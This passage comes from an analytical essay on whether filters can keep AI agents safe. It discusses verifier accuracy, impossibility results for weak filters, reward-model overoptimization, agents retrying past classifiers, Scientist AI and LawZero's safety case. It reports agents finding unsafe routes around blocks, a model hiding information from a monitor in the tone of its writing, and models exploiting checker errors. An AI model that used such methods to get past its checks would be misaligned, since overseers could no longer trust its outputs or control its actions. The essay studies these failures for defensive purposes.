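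Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated material, the ability to produce the facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. So for part of its training, a model can be a good filter for answers it could not have proposed.

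They found the same pattern in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, these figures imply that the model would accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

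This helps the filter, but not enough to make up for a weak proposer. If 1% of proposed scores were correct, only about 6% of accepted scores would be correct.

Filters can also be less up to date than proposers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. After a server migration, such a model might name the new server correctly as a proposer but, as a filter, still approve commands meant for the old one.

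The results for smaller models are mixed. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, widened the gap, which suggests that a small model could serve as a filter that needs little compute. But the small models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, and a filter depends more on rejecting.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to very difficult math problems and then judge the steps of their own solutions. On all but a few problems, each model's verdicts agreed with those of human experts on a larger share of steps than the experts marked correct. The paper infers that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

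The comparison does not show that judging is easier than solving. A filter that approved every step would agree with the experts only on the correct steps, so its score would equal the share of steps that were correct. Beating that score shows only that the models catch some errors. If 70% of the steps were wrong, a filter that rejected everything would agree with the experts 70% of the time and beat the 30% baseline. Each model also judged its own work, so the comparison does not test a filter weaker than its proposer.

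Davidson and colleagues correct for this by comparing each judge with one that always gives the more likely verdict. *Variation in Verification*, which covers 15 models in three domains, instead separately measures how often a judge recognises correct solutions and how often it recognises incorrect ones. This separation matters for filters because a judge that rarely rejects a correct answer may still accept many wrong ones, as Iyengar's judges did.

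The evidence on aesthetic judgement is thinner, because nobody can score the answers objectively. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models preferred stronger models' outputs to their own, although they could not produce outputs as good themselves. For plans with long-run effects on the world, there are no known answers to test a filter against.

### Can judgement be separated from intelligence?

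A theoretical result by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) appears to rule out weak filters altogether. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they consider a powerful, untrusted language model with one filter on its prompts and another on its answers. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, and therefore that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement.

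Mathematical proofs show that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also show that any model has a harmful counterpart, about equally fast, whose answers no efficient filter can tell from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The main proofs rely on a common assumption in cryptography, that some puzzles are quick to create but impossible to solve without a set amount of computing time. They also assume that the filter cannot see inside the model, and they require a prompt filter to let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could reject everything.

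The results show that such models can exist, but not that developers are likely to build one. Ball and colleagues accept that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

The result about answer filters also depends on a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access directly. In Lean, by contrast, the checker has access to the whole criterion. Ball and colleagues note that a filter for answers is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The results also do not apply to filters that read the model's internal state, like the small filter that Botta and colleagues used for matching brackets.

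The paper also contains a dilemma that does not depend on cryptography. A filter weaker than the model can miss harm that the model can produce, but a filter as strong as the model would itself need to be aligned, which is the original problem. It is also unclear why developers would use the untrusted model at all if they could use such a filter in its place. Ball and colleagues raise this objection to Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals that could act as a guardrail, because its designers accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees.

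### Why keep the untrusted model?

A filter can be as good as the proposer at judging plans and much worse at producing them, so the dilemma is wrong to treat strength as a single quantity. Lean is the extreme case, since it checks proofs more reliably than any AI model but could not replace the model that found the proof of local smoothing. With a filter of this kind, the untrusted model is still needed to produce the plans.

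The answer is less clear for an ideal step filter, which needs only a simple loop over a short menu of actions to produce a complete plan. Anyone who had such a filter and trusted it would not need the untrusted model for that task.

A strong judge may also be much cheaper to run than a strong proposer. Suppose a model explores a hundred approaches to a migration, writes 10,000 words on each, and then submits a 5,000-word plan. The model has written over a million words, but a judge of the same size only has to read 5,000 and give a verdict. A company could afford to have a slow, expensive model that it trusts check plans, even if having that model write them would cost too much. Ball and colleagues expect a guardrail as capable as the model it guards to cost about the same to run, but the judge's cost depends on how much of the proposer's work it has to repeat.

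Checking can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of Lean. The Xena post describes an attempt to check them that ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend the post's writer a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Developers can also train the judge differently from the proposer. If they reward the proposer when its plans succeed, they also reward plans that only appear to succeed. They could train a judge of similar ability on examples that people have labelled, so that it is never rewarded for a plan's success. The judge could then be easier to align than the proposer, although it can still learn the wrong lesson from its labels.

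With two systems, harm also requires both to fail. As with repeated checks, this protects much less if both tend to fail on the same plans, which may happen if they learned from similar data. Davidson and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI were both more than 90% accurate on past stock-market prices, but failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. A proposer that deliberately searched for harmful plans that the filter would approve would make the problem worse.

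A strong filter can therefore be worth having alongside an equally strong untrusted model. But using a model as a filter does not align it, so developers need separate reasons to trust it.

### What different criteria demand

How capable a filter must be depends heavily on its criterion. The table orders criteria roughly by the competence they require, with examples from the database migration.

| Criterion | Example | What the filter needs |
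|---|---|---|
| Formal validity | Each command is well formed | Fixed rules |
| A rule about observable facts | A tested backup exists before any deletion | A short program and access to the facts |
| Known kinds of harm | No command exposes customers' passwords | The ability to recognise familiar damage in unfamiliar forms |
| Usefulness for the task | The command brings the migration closer to completion | Knowledge of what the system has done, what remains and what each option would lead to |
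| Long-run effects | The company is better off in five years | Predictions about people, markets and other systems, and a standard for comparing outcomes |

Simple rules can correct many of an agent's errors. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tested checks on a small AI agent that answered questions by combining four facts. The agent answered none of ten questions without the checks, but answered eight and declined two with them. Simple rules, such as testing whether the answer appeared in anything the agent had looked up, made eight of the nine corrections without calling a language model. The pilot had only 47 runs, and much of the benefit came from making the agent stop instead of looping. Afoud and Wu also warn that rules let through any error they don't cover.

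When the kinds of harm are known, how capable a filter must be depends on how capable the proposer is. A command that openly prints a list of passwords is easy to catch. If a capable proposer spreads the same leak over several innocent-looking commands, the filter must be able to recognise what they do together. It still doesn't need to know how to run a migration, so a veto filter can specialise in ways that a selecting filter can't.

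Complexity theory suggests why the demands rise so steeply. If a plan only has to meet a condition that someone can demonstrate, one good piece of evidence is enough. But to confirm that a plan contains no hidden message, a filter may have to rule out every way of reading it. To tell whether a series of actions is the first half of an attempt to seize power, it may have to account for what the system could do next, how people could respond, and what the system could do after that. This is like judging a position in a difficult game, which takes much of the skill of a good player.

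Developers can sometimes replace a demanding criterion with a simpler one. For example, instead of having the filter predict whether anyone will need an old database next year, which is hard, they can easily require a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. In Grigorev's case, such a rule would have protected the student work even if the filter did not understand Terraform. Such replacements work best when the harm is reversible and someone has anticipated it.

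Long-run effects are the hardest to cover with rules, because no list includes everything that could go wrong over five years. A filter that predicts those effects needs much of the knowledge that a capable agent would use to bring them about. Ball and colleagues infer from their result about answers that, in some situations, carrying out an action may be the only way to judge how harmful it is.

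## What does reward hacking show about filters under pressure?

A filter can score almost every plan accurately and still pick a bad one, because choosing the highest score out of many favors the plans the filter overrates most. Each score combines how good a plan is with how wrong the filter is about it, so the winner among many plans usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the filter overrates it.

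Suppose that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution across plans with a standard deviation of one point. The top score out of ten plans is then about 2.2 points above average, of which 1.1 points are quality and 1.1 are error. Out of 1,000 plans, the top score is about 4.6 points above average, again half quality and half error. Going from ten plans to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles both the chosen plan's quality relative to the average and the amount by which the filter overrates it.

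Drawing more plans can make the chosen one worse if the filter's rare scoring mistakes are bigger than the real differences between plans. Suppose one migration plan in 100 is good, and one in 1,000 contains a script that reports every row as copied without copying any. The filter scores good plans above ordinary bad ones, but gives the false report the highest score. Best-of-n succeeds only if the draws include a good plan and no false report. The chance of success is 9% with ten draws and 57% with 100. It peaks at 72% with about 240, then drops to 37% with 1,000 and below 1% with 5,000.

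A yes-or-no filter that passed both the good plans and the false reports would do better on the same proposals. Its success rate would level off at the precision ceiling, which is 91% here. Best-of-n eventually fails almost completely because its filter ranks the false reports above the good plans. The proposer writes the false reports by chance, so nothing in the example is trying to cheat.

### The first measurements

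Researchers had often seen this effect before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then selected answers with the small models and scored the results with the large one. As selection became stronger, the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, rose at first and then fell.

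For best-of-n, the curve fitted a simple formula. If K is the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the proposer's usual ones, and d is its square root, then

true reward gained = d × (α − βd)

Here α is how quickly the reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 100 draws, it would reach zero at about five million. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

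Gao and colleagues think that the eventual fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. Increasing the proposer from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed how much the small reward models overrated its selected answers. This compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

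Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much selection a given amount of training data can support. In a simplified model, they prove that

true reward gained ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

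where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder cannot raise the limit.

Because logarithms grow slowly, extra data helps little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 37%. In experiments covering that range, the best true reward from up to 8,192 draws grew slowly, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the preferences.

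### Small average errors in the wrong place

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain how a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail under selection. They measure its error, ε², as the average squared difference between its scores and the true reward over the proposer's usual outputs. They also measure how well those outputs cover the better ones that a developer wants:

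C = the average, over the wanted outputs, of (target probability ÷ proposer's probability)

If the target is to choose evenly from the best 1% of the proposer's outputs, each of those outputs must become 100 times as likely, so C = 100. A higher C means poorer coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing an output, there is a case in which its true reward falls short of the target's by at least

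¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25, which is a lot if rewards run from 0 to 1. Even with an average squared error as small as 0.01, a reward model could be exactly right about 99% of outputs and wrong by a full point about the remaining 1%, and that 1% could be the outputs the developer wants.

This is a worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better, and the theorem applies only when C is at least 16. Still, it shows why a weaker proposer needs a more accurate reward model. If a share p of the proposer's plans is good and the target is to choose evenly among them, C is 1/p. If good plans drop from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the squared error has to fall from 0.01 to 0.001 to keep the bound at 0.25. The false-positive rate of a yes-or-no filter has to fall in the same way.

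Another problem with best-of-n is that its guaranteed performance can get worse with more draws. The guarantee depends on two sources of loss. One shrinks as draws are added, because they are more likely to include a good output. The other grows in proportion to √(n × ε²), so a hundredfold increase in draws can make it ten times larger. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

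Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Small language models produced the answers, and one of four reward models picked which one to return. With the weakest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, although the chosen answers' scores stayed high. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to unselected answers for one proposer, Phi-3-Mini. It also includes the remedy they propose.

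| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the two largest reward models, selecting from 8,192 answers still helped a great deal. Strong selection therefore does not always ruin the result, and how much selection a filter can withstand depends heavily on its quality.

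The remedy stops trusting high scores far from the proposer's usual outputs. It multiplies the proposer's probability for each output by a weight:

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The algorithm first uses a sample of outputs to find the λ that makes the average weight 1. It then draws outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The developer chooses β, which here controls caution and is unrelated to the β in the earlier formula. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no output can be more than about ten times as likely as it was under the proposer. A quantilizer has a similar cap, but the cap in best-of-n rises with every extra draw.

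With β fixed, extra draws cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. With the best β, the worst-case loss matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor, but the best β depends on C and ε², which the developer may not know. The remedy also works by leaving more of the choice to the proposer, so it helps little when the proposer rarely suggests anything good.

### How often current filters accept wrong answers

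*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward language models in training. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a checker that was itself a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Checkers based on language models tend to accept too much. One exception, a reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test with artificially corrupted solutions, but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

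These rates depend on the proposer, as in Iyengar's programming tests. One checker without a reference answer accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger model's.

Current models do better when they write a program to do the checking, but with a large loss of usefulness. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks that involved calling tools, changing records or editing code. For each task, the model had to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The tests included 798 attacks, which were invalid solutions designed to exploit gaps in the checking or fake signs of success.

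The programs accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the attacks, depending on the model that wrote them, and only 21% to 70% of valid solutions. GPT-6 Astra's programs had the best overall score in the main comparison, accepting 7.4% of attacks and 67% of valid solutions. On tasks that involved changing records, programs by another OpenAI model accepted no attacks but rejected 77% of valid solutions.

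Most of the wrong rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from programs that rejected every solution submitted for a task. In a task about handling a customer's credit-card application, for example, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless look-up. Resistance to attacks is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the filter also accepts valid work. Even the low rates come from a fixed set of attacks, and a search aimed at one filter could concentrate on what it misses.

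### When training does the selecting

Reinforcement learning is hard to compare with best-of-n because the result depends on how one measures selection pressure. Gao and colleagues found that at equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning was slower both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Some of the changes that training makes to a model add to the divergence without affecting the reward. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between score and true reward, but its true reward reached a higher peak.

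Aouad and colleagues found the same relationship between data and reward for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights a fixed sample of answers by their scores. The idealised method can't produce an answer outside that sample, but real training can make an answer common even if the model almost never gave it before. Best-of-n would need about 30 trillion draws to move a model 30 nats from its starting point.

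Training might also break the link between score and quality. If high-scoring answers tend to be true, picking the top answer out of 1,000 usually gives an unusually true one. Training could instead strengthen whatever in the model produces high scores without making its answers truer. It could also make them truer as well, in which case it would be no worse than sampling. Gao and colleagues found similar curves at equal scores, which suggests that the difference was modest for their models, but those models were small and are now old.

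A checker's errors matter most in training when the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of mathematics questions. The model still improved from 5% to 72% correct, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing a particular word. The trained model answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

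A filter's average error rate is a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a model is trained against it. The model can't exploit random errors, however common they are, but it can learn to trigger a rare, predictable error routinely. It still has to trigger the error often enough to be rewarded for it, so a weak model may never discover the error.

### An agent that tries again

An agent that retries after being blocked also puts pressure on the filter, even if its developers never train it on the filter's verdicts. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, points out that a system that retries until something passes is selecting for outputs that pass the filter. The errors that get through are the ones the filter is worst at catching. Suppose half of an agent's bad plans contain obvious mistakes, which the filter misses one time in ten, and half contain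 subtle ones, which it misses nine times in ten. Then 90% of the bad plans that pass contain subtle mistakes.

Commercial coding agents work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a blocked action redirects Claude to a different approach, and repeated blocks eventually prompt a request for the user's permission. The filter in Cursor, a rival coding tool, also sends the agent an explanation of each block, so the agent can narrow the action, use another tool or avoid the risky step. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

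The explanation helps an agent that is just trying to finish its work, and Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way or asks. But an agent set on a forbidden result would learn from the same explanation what to change. Repeated attempts alone could also be enough to get past a filter. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of violations in a small set of real cases. At that rate, five independent attempts would get at least one violation through 61% of the time.

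Real attempts to get past a filter are not independent, and more retries do not always succeed. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes tool-using agents supervised by a filter, with up to three retries after a block. In an online shopping domain, the filter stopped 94.1% of one model's rule-breaking proposals. The study concluded that five or ten retries would have made almost no difference. Agents either corrected themselves on the first retry or got stuck, rejected for the same reason every time.

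*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers this study, instead emphasises that the agents found other unsafe routes. As a result, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it rests on a single study. Getting stuck is also a limitation of the agent, and a more capable agent may vary its attempts more. A limit on retries, like the one in Claude Code, is therefore a sensible precaution that does not depend on how the agent behaves after a block.

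### Training against a filter or testing with it

Developers can use a filter to train a model or reserve it for testing the finished model. Training on the filter tends to make it a worse test, because a model that passes may be good or may only have learned what the filter misses. In the MONA loan experiment, for example, a model trained against a monitor learned to hide information about nationality in the tone of its writing.

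Developers may still do better to train against the filter than to hold it back as a test. Suppose that half the agents a company trains are safe, and that a filter it has never used in training passes 90% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones. An agent that passes is then 90% likely to be safe, and the company has to train two agents on average to get one that passes. If the company trains against the filter instead, nearly every agent may pass, which would make the test uninformative. The company is still better off than if it had kept the filter as a test if this training raises the share of safe agents to 95%, but not if it raises the share only to 70%.

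Holding a filter back from training also has limits. If a company rejects agent after agent and releases the first one that passes, it is doing rejection sampling with whole models, which can select an unsafe agent that the filter passes by mistake. Each rejection is also evidence that the training method rarely produces safe agents, which should lower confidence in the one that passes.

Training against one filter may also teach a model to fool a separate filter held back for testing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained models on the verdicts of one language-model judge and evaluated them with another. When the training judge was a reasoning model, the trained models' outputs misled the evaluating judge as well. A held-back filter is therefore more informative if it works differently from the one used in training, for instance by inspecting the database instead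 of reading the agent's report.

Developers can also keep repairing the filter during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback at intervals should raise the final true reward but would not remove the part of the error that comes from random noise. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers found inputs that a judge wrongly accepted and retrained the judge to reject them. The average number of such errors in later training runs fell from 655 to 42. But a new search found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

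Another method in the survey is to use a fully reliable checker for some training steps. Using it every ten steps prevented milder failures from becoming permanent. Preventing complete collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Does a robust filter have to be a planner?

These results count against the idea that today's reward models already contain a planner's competence. A reward model that could predict what a migration plan would do should not score a false report of success above a successful migration, no matter how many plans it compared. Many reward models fail this way once selection is strong enough, so at least part of their accuracy must come from features that usually accompany good answers. The results also undermine the premise that a proposer and filter together act well, because high scores after heavy selection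 are weak evidence of good outcomes.

GPT-6 Astra can carry out long tasks by itself, yet the checking programs it wrote accepted 7.4% of attacks. A system can therefore plan well and still be an unreliable filter. Such failures do not prove that a filter has no planning ability, and replacing the filter with a capable planner would not automatically solve the problem.

The results do support the claim that a filter could withstand strong search only if it correctly judged whatever plans that search found. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a similar standard for a model that checks another model's claims. The checker's chance of passing a false claim must stay within a single limit, whatever strategy the other model uses. A low average error rate on ordinary claims does not meet this standard, because a search can concentrate on the claims the checker gets wrong.

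A selecting filter that judges plans by their consequences would need a great deal of planning competence to meet the standard. The search might find plans that no person had considered, and the filter would have to work out what each would lead to. This doesn't apply to Lean, which can withstand an enormous search because it applies fixed rules, or to a filter that rejects everything unfamiliar, though such a filter would be useless for finding new solutions. How much competence the other filters need depends on the range of plans the search can find.

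The alignment researcher Alex Turner has questioned whether an aligned system needs such a robust judge at all. He distinguishes an AI that aims to get diamonds from one that aims to get a high rating from its internal diamond grader. The rating-seeking AI has a reason to study the grader and look for plans that it overrates. The diamond-seeking AI might contain the same grader, but it has learned from experience to come up with plans for getting diamonds, and deceiving its own grader isn't one of them. Similarly, he says, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as rating plans differently. Turner accepts that a bad plan could still get a high rating by accident, but he doesn't expect the diamond-seeking AI to search for one.

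Rohin Shah, whose debate with Yudkowsky appeared earlier, was not persuaded. He pointed out that Turner's diamond-seeking AI also generates changes to its plan and keeps those that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It therefore still chooses plans based on a model's predictions, and something in the system still has to detect when those predictions are wrong. A grader that could recognise plans to deceive it might work just as well.

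Shah also asked how developers would give an AI the right values. A child brought up to value hard work might come to value difficulty itself, take ever harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Both thought instilling good values would be hard, but Turner thought it would be much easier than getting good results from an AI that aims for high ratings.

Turner's argument has some force for systems with separate filters. A proposer that never looks for the filter's weaknesses will produce fewer plans that exploit them, so more plans can be drawn before the filter fails. But repeated sampling selects for the filter's mistakes whatever the proposer's goals. In the migration example, the false reports arose by chance in one plan in 1,000, and 5,000 draws made such a plan almost certain to win. Turner's approach also relies on the system that produces the plans having good values, but people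 usually propose action filters because they do not trust that system.

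## Does a filter that can plan also have goals?

A filter can predict what an action would lead to without preferring any outcome. Two filters might both reject a command to delete the old customer database, one only because it predicts lost orders, and the other because blocking the deletion would stall a migration and get the filter wider permissions. Only the second is goal-directed, but nobody could tell them apart by their outputs on this command.

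If developers can reliably build the first kind, a filter could match a dangerous agent's knowledge and still be much safer. The most detailed plan for this comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he directs research.

### A predictor with nothing at stake

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities and take no actions. One intended use is as a filter. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and separate code would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold.

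The proposal divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as running commands or sending emails. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. It would also have very few affordances, since it can only output a probability, and each question has one correct answer given the data and the system's starting assumptions.

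Under their broad definition of a goal, a classifier has a preference if it gives one category twice the weight of another, but not if it is trained to match the frequencies in its data. Most useful filters would count as having a preference, because a missed data loss costs a company far more than a needless block. Scientist AI moves that preference out of the predictor and into the threshold for blocking. If the predictor gives a command a 3% chance of losing orders, a company with a 1% threshold blocks it, while a company that is only moving test data might set the threshold at 10% and let it run. The prediction is the same in both cases, and people can read and change the threshold.

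The filter would also have to interpret instructions. A rule against harming customers might cover only lost data, or it might also cover an hour without service. Scientist AI would average over both readings, weighted by their probability. If it gave a 40% probability to the reading that includes lost service, and a command was certain to take the website down for an hour, the estimated chance of breaking the rule would be at least 40%. It would average over theories about the world in the same way. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that a command will corrupt the tables, the estimate should be 50%, whereas ordinary training might produce a model that had arbitrarily picked one theory and was confident in it.

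Bengio and colleagues want the filter to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, and Ball and colleagues' results on weaker filters support that requirement. Scientist AI is therefore the kind of filter this argument is about, and the case for its safety depends on the claim that it has no goals.

### How its training would differ

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of human text, then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both stages can produce goals that nobody intended. A model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their drives, including self-preservation, and rewarding approved answers favours outputs for their effects on readers.

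Scientist AI would learn from different data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a process called contextualisation, which would sort the training data into two types. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven mathematical results would enter as facts. Everything else would enter as a statement someone made, with its source and date. For example, "Red is the best color" would become the fact that a particular person wrote those words.

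This would be useful in a filter. If an agent writes in its log that the backup is complete, a language model may carry on as though it were. Scientist AI would record that the agent wrote this, then estimate whether the backup exists. It would likewise treat an instruction in the log to ignore all previous instructions as only a fact about what somebody wrote.

The predictor still has to learn what is true, even though most of its data records only what people have said. LawZero would make it explain why someone made each claim, with the claim's truth considered as one possible cause. A single fact, such as that a chemical is poisonous, can explain thousands of separate reports, so representing the fact itself would help a system that looks for compact explanations. This is an assumption, which LawZero proposes to test, for example by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers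 about a claim and its paraphrases.

The other difference is in what training rewards. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. To remove this incentive, LawZero requires that no part of the training depend on what happens as a result of the predictor's answers, which it calls consequence invariance. Developers could not even choose between saved versions of the predictor by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, because that would favour versions whose forecasts made themselves come true. The predictor could still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

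Nobody yet knows how well this would work in a large system. The 2026 safety case lists what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed fine-tuning an existing language model as a guardrail for the short term. They accept that this would give weaker assurance, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

### What the safety case proves

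In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden aims. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start from a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the risk of that event, compared with never giving an answer, by more than a chosen amount. Their theorem is

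chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is defined by a thought experiment in which a predictor's internal numbers are set at random and the possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

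The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the overall dangerous share is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is difficult, and the paper relies on informal arguments for it. If C were a trillion in the example, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose Scientist AI checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot, and that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 manipulative messages to each. The filter would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

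The example's weak point, though, is its assumption that the predictor's errors are independent. A predictor that underrated the harm of flattery might misjudge most of the 10,000 messages for that one reason. The paper's appendix notes a similar possibility, that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely without scoring worse.

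The argument for a small C is that training never receives a signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if some feature it rewards is correlated with being dangerous. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

A simpler argument does not require C to be small. With enough training, the predictor approaches the ideal answer to every question, so it is safe if the ideal predictor would be safe behind the same guardrail. That condition needs its own justification, because many individually acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of a disaster by 5%, and the increases compound, the odds end up about 130 times as high, which would raise a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about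 12%.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

The theorem leaves out honest mistakes, which matter a great deal for a filter. It assumes that harm requires coordination by the predictor, but when the predictor judges another system's plans, that system can do the coordinating. A proposer that searches thousands of migration plans can find one whose danger the filter underestimates, even if the filter has no hidden agenda and only makes scattered errors. Reward models already fail in this way when developers select strongly for high scores. A filter without goals would not help the proposer on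 purpose, which removes one serious worry, but it could still misjudge the plans the search finds.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Critics have long pointed out that people act on predictions, so even a system that only answers questions can influence events. Suppose a trusted predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 90%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank probably fails, but if it announces 2%, they leave their money in and the bank probably survives. Both forecasts could be accurate, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the system gives, and therefore probably whether the bank fails.

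The safety case includes a cleaner example. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and a predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right. If the announced probability is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. The predictor could steer the marker to +5 without ever making an error by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

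The formal version of consequence invariance would exclude this. It requires that if two possible futures are interchangeable given the past and the system's starting assumptions, swapping them does not change how the predictor treats them. Left and right are interchangeable here, so any pull towards +5 would have to come with an equal pull towards −5. However, the predictor could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the training process, but not the trained predictor, to have this symmetry, because a real predictor's mistakes will rarely be symmetrical.

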